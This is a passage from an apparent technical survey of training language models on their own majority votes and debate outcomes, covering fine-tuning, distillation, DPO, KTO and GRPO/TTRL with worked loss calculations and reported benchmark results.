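Separately fine-tuned agents did better than copies of one fine-tuned model for all four models on all three kinds of problem, and by 2.0 to 5.0 points on MATH. Training the critics accounts for much of this advantage. Without it, accuracy on MATH fell by amounts ranging from 2.2 points for Phi-3 to 9.8 points for GPT-3.5, and both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 did worse than they had in debates without any fine-tuning.

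The paper also compares the group with STaR, a method by Zelikman and colleagues that uses ground-truth labels to select traces. On MATH, the group of Phi-3 agents scored 58.8% and STaR scored 51.8%, but STaR's final model seems to have answered alone. It is fairer to compare STaR with the single fine-tuned model, which scored 50.2%. STaR also beat the single model by 0.6 points with Mistral and by 4.1 with GPT-3.5, so the true labels probably gave a small advantage.

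### Five iterations

After each iteration, the newly trained agents can debate the same 500 problems again to produce new training data. Between the end of the first iteration and the end of the fifth, the Phi-3 group's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and the Mistral group's from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single-model version stopped improving after one iteration and then declined.

The gain per iteration averaged less than two points, which is within the margin of error of a single score. The steady rise in two models is more convincing than any single gain, and it went well beyond what debate achieved without training.

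Only the whole group reaches these scores, so a user has to run three generators and three critics, with summaries in between, for every problem. In the experiments with open models, this took 120 to 240 gigabytes of GPU memory and 12 to 24 hours of inference across several GPUs. The gains for a single model, shown in the second column of the table, are modest.

### Measuring variety

Subramaniam and colleagues measured variety among the agents in several ways:

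- They calculated how unlikely one critic found the other critics' traces. A higher average negative log-likelihood, the same quantity as in the SFT loss, means that the agents write more differently.
- They converted traces into lists of numbers with T5, a separate language model, and subtracted the cosine similarity of each pair from 1. Traces with similar content should have a low score.
- They calculated the share of final answers that did not match the vote, which is 1 minus the agreement rate.
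- They used another small model, Gemma-2, to estimate how far the agents' output probabilities diverged.

By each measure, variety in the group held steady or increased over the iterations, while variety in the single-model version declined.

The measure based on answers is the most relevant to voting, because agents can phrase their solutions differently and still make the same mistake. But an improving model should disagree with itself less, so a fall in variety is a warning only if accuracy fails to rise, as happened with the single model. Accuracy and variety rose together in the group, but both were changing with each iteration, so the correlation does not prove that variety caused the improvement.

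Two simpler ways to create variety were less effective. Raising the single model's sampling temperature to 2 produced more varied traces but lower accuracy than the group's. Giving each agent an identity in its prompt, such as "GEN1", left LLaMA-3 at 50.8% on MATH, about the same as an ordinary debate.

A small mathematical model in the paper shows how separate training data could make identical agents diverge. Each agent has a skill level on each of three topics, and the three levels add up to 1. Because an agent trains on problems it gets right, a skill S grows to S × (1 + S), and the skills are then rescaled to add up to 1. If an agent by chance has 0.36 on one topic and 0.32 on each of the others, the first skill reaches 0.37 after one round and 0.42 after five. Another agent may drift towards a different topic, but agents that all trained on the same pooled data would drift together.

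The model explains why the agents diverge but not why they improve, because their total skill never changes. It also suggests why a plain vote would make poor use of specialists. With one specialist per topic, the other two agents could outvote it on its own subject, so the group depends on critics that can recognise the better solution.

### Distilling a debate into one model

Distillation trains a model to imitate a more capable model or system, so that users no longer pay for the original. Huang and colleagues tried an early version by training smaller PaLM models on the largest model's traces that matched its majority vote. The 62-billion-parameter model rose from 29.7% to 57.4% on GSM8K, slightly above the 56.5% scored by the original 540-billion-parameter model. The smaller model gained far more than models usually do from their own votes, because both the labels and the reasoning came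 from a much stronger model.

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to debates. In their main experiments, five copies of a large model, usually Qwen3-32B, debated each problem, and smaller models learned from the traces that reached the right answer. They gave priority to traces in which an agent made a mistake and then corrected it. Across their experiments, distillation raised a single model's accuracy by an average of 4.8%, bringing it close to that of the debate.

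This figure probably overstates what a developer could achieve without labels, because Luo and colleagues checked the traces against ground-truth labels. They found that simple SFT on the traces gave inconsistent results, while a more elaborate method that scored individual reasoning steps and then applied GRPO improved accuracy more reliably. Using ten or twenty agents instead of five slightly helped a student model with 8 billion parameters but did not help one with 0.6 billion, which may have been too small to learn from such varied traces.

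### Distilling a vote one token at a time

SFT shows the model a complete solution but not where its own failed attempts went wrong. On-policy self-distillation is meant to provide that information by using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the problem and a majority trace, while the student's contains only the problem. The student first writes a trace. Both then compute next-token probabilities at each point in that trace, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

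Take the failed solution to the cyclist problem, which added the miles ridden when it should have subtracted them. Suppose that just before the sign, the student gives "minus" a probability of 0.3 and "plus" 0.7. The teacher, with a correct solution in its prompt, gives them 0.8 and 0.2. One common measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.7) = 0.53.

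Reducing it makes "minus" more likely at the point where the solution failed. If the majority trace were wrong, the same step could make the student more likely to make that error.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples eight traces per problem and requires at least half to agree on an answer. The longest majority trace goes into the teacher's prompt, and the student trains only on minority traces. Traces cut off before they reach an answer still count against the agreement rate, but the student does not train on them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for Qwen3 models run without the long reasoning they can write before answering.

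| Training | Uses reference solutions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| SFT | Yes | 42.7% | 43.4% |
| Self-distillation | Yes | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Self-distillation from majority traces | No | 49.5% | 54.3% |

With long reasoning switched on, both models started near 75% and gained only about two points from fine-tuning on the majority traces. Each self-distillation score comes from whichever of several checkpoints did best on the test problems, which inflates the scores somewhat. Li and colleagues had not yet repeated the runs to measure chance variation.

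The last row does not show that voted solutions are better for training than correct ones, because the version with reference solutions was trained on only one trace per problem, usually a much shorter one, without selecting traces that disagreed with the reference. When Gkountouras and colleagues changed only the solution in the teacher's prompt, majority traces gave 76.5% on AMC and verified correct solutions gave 76.9%. On GPQA, where the original votes were less accurate, majority traces gave 54.6% and verified correct solutions gave 62.5%.

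Their experiment also gives the most direct comparison with SFT. On 83 AMC problems, the untrained model scored 66.0% and SFT on the selected majority trace raised this to 67.4%. Self-distillation from the same trace reached 76.5% when it trained on all the sampled traces, and 73.0% when it left out the minority traces. Training used the test problems themselves, but not their answers. The model also gained 7.0 points on the 2024 AIME problems and 5.0 on GPQA, neither of which was in its training data.

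The reasoning in the teacher's prompt again mattered more than the label. When the prompt included only the majority answer, accuracy on AMC reached 69.5%, about the same as when it included a majority trace from an unrelated problem. In similar tests by Li and colleagues, training with answer-only prompts lowered the model's accuracy.

Gkountouras and colleagues grouped 1,493 results from several models and tests by whether the most common answer in the original vote was right and whether it had at least half the votes. Accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 points where that answer was right but had less than half the votes, and by 4.3 points where it was right with at least half. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points where a wrong answer had at least half the votes. There were only 41 such cases, but Ding's results for gpt-4.1 on GPQA suggest that other models could have many more.

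A strict agreement threshold works badly when the student trains only on minority traces. Li and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model scored 58.6% with a threshold of 0.3, 57.1% with 0.5 and 44.4% with 0.9. With eight samples, a threshold of 0.9 requires unanimity, which leaves no minority traces to train on. Unsurprisingly, the last score is close to the untrained model's 43.6%.

More samples per problem help up to a point. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026), which tests a related method on Qwen3-1.7B, reports more accurate majority answers with 20 samples than with five, but only a small improvement overall. Repeating the training helps even less. Gkountouras and colleagues found that a second pass with fresh traces added at most one point and a third made the model worse.

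## Preference training on majority against minority traces

Preference training also uses the minority traces that SFT discards, so the model can learn from how minority solutions differ from majority ones.

### From votes to pairs

The simplest rule pairs every majority trace with every minority trace on the same problem and marks the majority trace as preferred. In the cyclist problem, agents 1 and 2 answered 27, while agent 3 used the equation 45 + 30t = 45 and got 0. The rule therefore produces two pairs, with agent 1's trace preferred to agent 3's in one and agent 2's preferred to agent 3's in the other.

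When the majority answer is right, every pair trains the model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. If the majority is wrong, the model learns to prefer a wrong answer, and the rejected answer may be another wrong one or, as in the debate about the full tank of petrol, the right one.

Debates can often end in a wrong answer even when one of the agents has found the right one. When Bertalanič and Fortuna ran debates between copies of Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, at least one agent found the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the team's final answer was right on only 20.7%. On many of the problems where an agent found the right answer but the team got it wrong, preference training would reject a correct trace, or never use it because the agent had abandoned it before the last round.

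Pairing every majority trace with every minority trace produces the most pairs for problems with close votes. With ten samples, a six-to-four vote gives 24 pairs, a nine-to-one vote gives nine, and a unanimous vote gives none. SFT on every majority trace gives more weight to problems with high agreement, but training on all of these pairs gives more weight to close votes, where the label is least reliable. A developer can avoid this by taking the same number of pairs from each problem.

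Three-way ties are best left out of the training data. Suppose three agents give different answers, one of them right, and the program picks a winner at random and pairs it with each of the other two. The right answer wins a third of the time, and both pairs then favour it. It loses two-thirds of the time, and one of the two pairs then counts against it. On average, a tie produces two-thirds of a pair for the right answer and two-thirds of a pair against it, so it adds noise without teaching the model which answer is right.

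### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human preferences. For a majority trace y⁺ and a minority trace y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))]).

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to the whole trace, and p₀ is the probability assigned by the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a trace has become. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Larger values of β keep the model closer to the reference. Samanta and colleagues used 0.1.

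Before training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose that training then makes agent 1's trace twice as likely and agent 3's trace one-tenth as likely. The difference between the logarithms is log 20, or 3.0, and the loss falls to

−log σ(0.1 × 3.0) = 0.55.

These changes are small for a long text. If each token in a 200-token trace becomes about 1% less likely, the whole trace becomes about one-tenth as likely.

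Each update is scaled by a weight that falls as the model gets better at separating the pair. The weight is 0.50 at the start and 0.43 after the changes above, and it would be 0.57 if the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

DPO can reduce the loss without making the majority trace more likely. If agent 1's trace became half as likely and agent 3's one-fortieth as likely, the difference would still be log 20 and the loss still 0.55. In Samanta and colleagues' training runs, majority traces became slightly more likely or stayed about the same, while minority traces became much less likely. They conclude that the training works mainly by discouraging minority answers.

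### Right answers with faulty reasoning

The loss uses the probability of the whole trace, so it rewards a majority trace's mistakes along with its correct steps. Suppose a fourth agent subtracts 18 from 45 and answers 27. It has treated a speed as a distance and reached the right answer by coincidence, but its trace would still be preferred to agent 3's, which at least calculated the closing speed correctly.

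Pairing the traces helps a little because Agents 1 and 3 both work out that the gap closes at 30 miles per hour, so the push towards that step in one trace partly cancels the push away from it in the other. The update should have the most effect at the equation, where the two traces differ. But pairing can't remove a faulty step that appears only in majority traces.

Agreement on an answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that debate on medical questions reduced the detectable contradictions between agents but also made their reasoning less similar. Samanta and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not directly check intermediate steps.

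### Training on single traces with KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss that needs only a good or bad mark for each trace. They based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. If r is log(p(y) / p₀(y)), the same logarithm as in DPO, the losses are

majority trace: λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

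minority trace: λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))].

The reference point z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The program estimates it by pairing each problem with a trace written for a different problem. If training raised the probability of all traces indiscriminately, z would rise along with r and the loss on majority traces would not improve. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes those traces from the rest.

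The weights λ₊ and λ₋ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad traces. In the earlier audit of 200 debates, 120 were unanimous and 80 split two to one, giving 520 majority traces and 80 minority traces. DPO would get 160 pairs from the split debates and none from the unanimous ones, while KTO could use all 600 traces. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With λ₊ set to 1, λ₋ should therefore be between about 4.3 and 6.5.

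KTO worked well with very uneven numbers of good and bad examples in experiments that used judgements of response quality rather than votes. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still outperformed DPO after 90% of the good examples were removed. On another 7-billion-parameter model, replacing DPO with KTO raised GSM8K accuracy from 40.0% to 53.5%.

They also suggest that KTO tolerates some wrong labels, because examples with an extreme r have little effect on training. This offers less protection against wrong majority votes. An isolated mislabelled example may be hard for the model to learn, but the model already gives a wrong majority answer readily, so KTO will not necessarily ignore it.

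### Weighting pairs by the vote margin

Self-consistency preference optimisation applies preference training to an ordinary vote. In the version tested on GSM8K and MATH by Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, the model writes eight traces for each problem. The method takes one trace with the most common answer and one with the least common answer, and keeps the pair only if the winning answer has at least half the votes. It weights the pair by

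w = (votes for the preferred answer − votes for the rejected answer) / 8.

A vote of six to one to one gives a weight w of 5/8, and a vote of four to three to one gives 3/8. A tie gives 0, so it has no effect on training. The loss is the DPO loss multiplied by w, plus a similarly weighted SFT term that rewards raising the probability of the preferred trace. The SFT term discourages the model from lowering the probability of both traces.

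Rejecting only the least common answer can limit the damage when the majority is wrong. Suppose four samples give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and one gives a different wrong answer. Pairing every majority trace with every minority trace produces 16 pairs, 12 of which reject the right answer. Prasad and colleagues' rule produces a single pair, which prefers the more common wrong answer to the less common one. Training on that pair does not reinforce the right answer, but it also does not directly push the model away from it.

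They also had a model write new problems and filtered them by the same threshold, since a problem without a clear winning answer may be badly posed. The table gives results for Llama-3 8B after two training iterations. Each vote uses eight samples.

| Training | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.8% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| SFT on majority traces | 56.7% | 62.6% | 17.0% | 20.2% |
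| Preference pairs chosen by a reward model | 50.1% | 61.3% | 18.1% | 22.6% |
| Preference pairs chosen by the vote | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

Voting produced better preference pairs than the reward model, a separate model trained to score responses, even though the reward model's training data included problems from both sets. Prasad and colleagues found that the reward model ranked a wrong response above a right one more often than voting did. After training on votes, single-answer accuracy was within a point of the accuracy reached with ground-truth labels.

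Weighting by margin raised single-answer accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points over an unweighted version, depending on the dataset and iteration. With a majority vote over eight answers, however, the unweighted model was a point more accurate on MATH after two iterations, although the paper says that weighting was better in every case.

The experimenters also measured the drawbacks of a strict agreement threshold. The table shows single-answer accuracy on MATH after one iteration and the accuracy gap between preferred and rejected answers, which they calculated from the answer key.

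| Minimum share of votes | Accuracy gap within pairs | Training pairs | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

Better pairs made up for having fewer of them until the threshold reached 70%. At that point, training barely improved on the original 14.5%.

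The supply of rejected traces also shrinks as the model improves. After one iteration, the model gave the same answer in all eight samples on more problems, so Prasad and colleagues drew another eight at a higher temperature to get answers they could reject. The model may seldom make some of those mistakes at its normal temperature. A third iteration added less than a point of single-answer accuracy on either dataset.

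### Preference training on debates

Samanta and colleagues call their method Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. It uses the debates already described, with three agents and two rounds, and trains the model on the last-round traces or, with GRPO, on new ones. Each training prompt includes the peer context an agent had read, so the model practises responding to other solutions as well as solving problems. Pairing traces from different agents requires care because DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, and each agent had a different prompt.

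They tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, training separately on 1,500 problems from each of three mathematics datasets and testing on 500 others. To save memory, they stored the weights in 4-bit form and trained only small added sets of weights. They also limited every response to 256 tokens. The table shows the accuracy of the final vote after a debate, averaged over three training runs.

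| Model and problems | Before training | SFT | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 32.4% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 46.5% | 42.6% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 49.6% | 50.5% | 54.1% | 63.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 24.2% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 32.6% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 37.8% | 35.3% | 48.3% | 52.9% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 65.6% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 21.6% | 40.1% | 48.7% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
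| Phi-4B, MATH | 44.4% | 45.5% | 49.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 79.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| Phi-4B, MathQA | 49.6% | 50.9% | 63.1% | 51.5% | 51.4% |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 32.8% | 34.1% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 74.0% | 66.3% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Llama-8B, MathQA | 44.6% | 44.1% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Average | 46.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.0% | 59.2% |

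KTO did best for the two smaller models and DPO for Llama-8B. GRPO was clearly best on two of Phi-4B's three datasets, where preference training changed little. GRPO has also outperformed DPO more generally in other experiments. SFT added only 1.5 points on average and made Llama-8B worse on GSM8K.

The trained models also improved when they answered alone. The next table averages accuracy over the three datasets.

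| Model, one answer | Before training | SFT | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 11.9% | 13.9% | 23.3% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3B | 36.4% | 35.1% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| Phi-4B | 45.6% | 46.1% | 50.0% | 47.8% | 48.5% |
| Llama-8B | 36.8% | 32.0% | 41.7% | 50.1% | 58.2% |

On MATH alone, DPO raised Llama-8B's single-answer accuracy from 22.9% to 46.0%. Across all four models, the average after DPO was 46.6%, about the same as the 46.4% debates reached before training. A user could therefore get similar accuracy from one trace instead of six. Some of the improvement came from the models finishing within the length limit and putting answers in the required format, and this part of the gain matters less when responses can be longer.

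Samanta and colleagues print a version of the KTO loss that, unlike the standard one, omits the reference point z and takes the logarithm of σ. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tested these changes separately, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4 points without z and by 11 points with the logarithm. If Samanta and colleagues used the printed formula in their experiments, KTO might have done even better with its standard loss.

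### What peer context teaches

Samanta and colleagues also trained models without the peer context to see what it contributed. The DPO averages below cover all four models on MATH and GSM8K.

| Measure | Trained without peer context | Trained with peer context |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, before reading others | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| One agent, after reading others | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Final vote | 61.5% | 62.5% |

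With DPO, peer context made agents better at using other solutions but did not improve their initial answers. Its effect on the final vote was small on average, and Qwen-2B's vote was slightly less accurate with peer context on both datasets.

Peer context mattered much more in some of the other training runs. Llama-3B trained by KTO without it scored 27.0% on MATH in debate, down from 37.8% before training. When trained with peer context, it scored 51.8%. KTO results for the other models were mixed, so the gap may reflect a failed run rather than a typical effect.

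A model trained for debate may depend on debate to perform well. *MADA-RL* (2026), which trains compact models as separate generators and critics, reports that its model scored 5.2 points lower without debate, a larger drop than any baseline model had. Developers who want a model to work without debate should test it that way, since a better debate score may not carry over.

### Small gains after the first iteration

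Samanta and colleagues ran three iterations of debate and training on MATH and GSM8K. The average accuracy of the final vote was 52.0% before training, then 64.1%, 64.4% and 65.2% after successive iterations. Single-answer accuracy rose from 37.3% to 51.0% after the first iteration, but only to 51.8% after two more.

They report that either the second or the third iteration gave the best result in 23 of 24 comparisons. This count somewhat overstates the improvement, because it gives later training two chances to beat the first iteration. If all three iterations were equally good, one of the later two would still be the best about two-thirds of the time. The later gains are probably real, but they may not justify running two more sets of debates.

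Part of the slowdown may come from a shortage of disagreement, because unanimous debates have no minority traces and so supply no preference pairs. In Qwen-2B's debates on GSM8K, the first iteration raised the share of unanimous votes from 13.4% to 43.4%. It also cut three-way splits from 45.6% to 19.8%, which removed many unreliable labels.

### Debate against single-round votes

Samanta and colleagues also compared training on debates with training on the first round's vote. One baseline used GRPO with that vote, much as in *TTRL*. The other used DPO in a similar way to Prasad and colleagues, but did not weight pairs by the vote margin. The table shows single-answer accuracy. The starting scores differ from those in the main experiment, so the two sets of gains are not directly comparable.

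| Model and problems | Before training | GRPO, first-round vote | DPO, first-round vote | DPO, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 9.4% | 27.4% | 11.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 40.2% | 45.5% | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 39.8% | 45.9% | 39.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 36.0% | 43.5% | 39.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4% | 50.9% | 42.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 72.8% | 50.5% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
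| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 76.4% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 83.7% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 67.8% | 54.3% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

DPO on debates beat DPO on first-round votes in all eight settings, by an average of 11 points on MATH and 4 on GSM8K. It beat GRPO in six, and the two losses, both with Qwen-2B, were small enough to be due to chance. DPO on debates took 0.73 to 1.68 GPU-hours, compared with 0.075 to 0.58 for DPO on first-round votes and 2.2 to 7.7 for GRPO.

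The whole debate procedure did better in this comparison, but the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better labels. The debate version also trains on second-round traces, which agents wrote after reading two other agents' solutions, and it includes peer context in the prompts. Peer context is unlikely to explain the advantage, since it made almost no difference to DPO's single-answer accuracy in the earlier test. The second-round traces are a more plausible cause, since a second attempt gives a weak model another chance to finish a solution within 256 tokens.

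The missing weights might matter because of ties. With only three samples, a two-to-one vote has a weight of 1/3 and a three-way split has a weight of 0. Weighting would therefore mainly remove the ties, since all the remaining pairs have the same weight. If the baseline kept the ties, it trained on many randomly chosen labels, and debate might have outperformed it partly by resolving ties that the baseline could have dropped. Prasad and colleagues also used eight samples for each problem, which makes ties less common and the ranking of the answers more reliable.

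Better labels probably also account for some of the gain. A vote over three independent samples can improve average accuracy by at most a quarter. On MATH in the main experiment, debate before training exceeded that limit by 23 points for Qwen-2B, 4 for Llama-8B, 3 for Llama-3B and 1 for Phi-4B. DPO on debates outperformed DPO on first-round votes by 14, 13, 9 and 7 points respectively, so the models rank in the same order on both measures. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern, and finishing more solutions in the second round would improve both the labels and the traces.

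Debate may help models less if they already finish their answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with voting at equal compute and found that debate had an advantage of only about one point for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and no clear difference for Llama-3.1-8B. Debating agents were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that revised their answers alone. Those errors would not enter DPO's training data, because unanimous votes give no pairs, but SFT and KTO would treat all the wrong traces as good examples.

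A cleaner test would use the same prompts and first-round traces twice, labelling the traces once by the first vote and once by the debate's final vote, so that any difference after training would come from the labels. Another baseline could let each agent revise its answer without seeing the others, to measure how much a second attempt helps by itself. A developer working with small models and short responses still has good reason to try DPO on debates, but should first compare it with DPO on six independent samples per problem, with ties removed.

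## Reinforcement learning with the vote as reward

SFT and DPO usually train on traces the model generated before training began. GRPO instead scores new traces during training, giving a reward of 1 to each trace whose final answer matches the vote and 0 to the others.

### From eight scores to one update

The size of each change depends on the trace's advantage, for which the usual formula is

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation,

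where the average and the standard deviation cover the group of traces written for that problem.

Suppose the label for the cyclist problem is 27 and five of eight new traces end in 27. The average score is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each matching trace gets an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484 = 0.77, and each of the other three gets −0.625 / 0.484 = −1.29. The positive and negative advantages cancel, since 5 × 0.77 and 3 × 1.29 both round to 3.9.

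Samanta and colleagues subtract the average but do not divide by the standard deviation. The table compares the two versions.

| Traces matching the label | Matching trace, divided | Other trace, divided | Matching trace, undivided | Other trace, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
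| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives more influence to groups that nearly agree. In a group of eight, a lone dissenting trace then gets a penalty 2.6 times as large as a losing trace would get in an even split, compared with 1.75 times without the division. If the lone dissenter is right, the larger penalty pushes the model harder away from the correct answer.

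Every token in a trace gets the same advantage, so a correct step in a minority trace becomes less likely along with the mistake. To keep each update small, GRPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If the ratio of the two is ρ and the advantage is A, the token contributes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A),

where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 in the settings used by Srivastava and colleagues. A token in a matching trace that started with a probability of 0.50 therefore stops adding to the update once it reaches 0.60. Most versions also penalise divergence from the original model.

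The reward depends only on which answer wins the vote, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this loss of information. A losing answer with three votes out of eight gets a reward of zero, the same as an answer that appeared once.

### Labels that stay fixed and labels that change

Samanta and colleagues run all the debates before training and use the resulting answers as fixed labels. TTRL instead takes a new vote each time it trains on a problem, so its labels change as the model changes.

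Suppose a debate settled on 27, but the model working alone now answers 27 in two of eight traces and answers 0 in four. If the debate's answer is kept as the label, the two traces ending in 27 get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A fresh vote would make 0 the label and train the model away from 27. A fixed debate label can therefore teach the model an answer it seldom reaches alone, which helps if the debate was right and does harm if it was wrong.

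A new vote usually reinforces the answer that already leads. The label can change if the vote is close enough for chance to decide it, or if training on other problems changes how the model answers the current one. Otherwise, a popular wrong answer can gain votes as training continues, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and proposes giving a positive reward only to answers that meet a strict agreement requirement.

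Fixed labels are also easier to audit, because a hand-checked sample stays valid until the next set of debates. The choice between fixed and changing labels does not depend on GRPO. Wang and colleagues, for example, use majority votes from the model as it trains with an online form of DPO.

### How TTRL works

*TTRL* measures a model's accuracy on the same test questions it trained on. The model writes 64 traces for each problem, and a program takes the majority vote over all their answers. The model then trains with GRPO on only 32 of the traces to save computation, since training on a trace takes much more than counting its answer.

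The model made 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through the AMC problems and 80 through the 2024 AIME problems. If each pass covered every problem once, MATH-500 alone took 320,000 traces. The table shows the accuracy of a single trace before and after training. Each set of questions had its own training run.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
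| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The average gain was 24 points on MATH-500, 20 on AMC and 15 on AIME, but only 2.4 on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. Training that model on one set of questions also raised its scores on the others, so it did not just memorise answers. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results to GRPO on MATH-500.

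Some starting scores look too low to reflect the models' ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, scored 14 points below the general Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. The 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its traces on the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072 limit, and training cut the average to 624. Much of its gain probably came from learning to stop and answer in the required format.

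A later replication supports this reading. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on Qwen2.5 models already trained to follow instructions, and their MATH-500 scores rose by only 7 to 8 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained 10.2 points, compared with 17.7 in the original paper. The replication voted over 32 traces instead of 64, which may account for part of the difference. Its GPQA gains were larger, but Qwen3-1.7B's rise from 13.1% to 22.2% still left it below the 25% expected from guessing on these four-option questions.

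Unfinished answers don't explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME even though it had room for 32,768 tokens per trace. However, that test has only 30 problems.

Bai and colleagues' method, TTVS, adds reworded versions of some problems. The model rewrites a problem only if between 12.5% and 87.5% of the traces for that problem agree on an answer, which excludes problems whose traces are nearly unanimous or badly split. The rewording raised average accuracy by about 2 to 8 points over TTRL on the Qwen models. It also gives the model more prompts to train on, so a fair test would give ordinary TTRL the same number of extra traces.

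### How a model can beat its first vote

In *TTRL*, trained models were more accurate than a vote over the untrained model's answers, even though that vote might seem to limit what a model can learn from them. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on the AMC problems, the average accuracy of its single traces was more than 20 points above that of the original model's 16-way vote. Single traces from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were also more accurate than the original model's 64-way vote on every set of questions tested, and voting after training raised accuracy further.

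This is possible because the labels can change during training. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one problem and 45% of the time on another that needs the same technique, and each problem has a single common wrong answer. Voting rewards the technique on the first problem but initially penalises it on the second. If the first effect is stronger, accuracy on the second problem can rise past 50%. The vote there then usually picks the right answer, so training on both problems rewards the technique. The same process can also turn a right vote into a wrong one.

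But the AMC ceiling was probably low. The 1.5B model scored 48.9% in the main results. If the run behind the 20-point comparison ended at about the same level, the original vote was right on at most 29% of the problems, hardly more than the 28.6% for a single trace. Many answers were probably missing or unreadable, and a model can exceed such a ceiling largely by completing its answers.

TTRL also helped less on harder problems. In separate runs on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, the 1.5B model gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. The paper also reports failed runs on AIME, which it attributes to unsuitable temperatures and batch sizes.

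### The Debate, Train, Evolve loop

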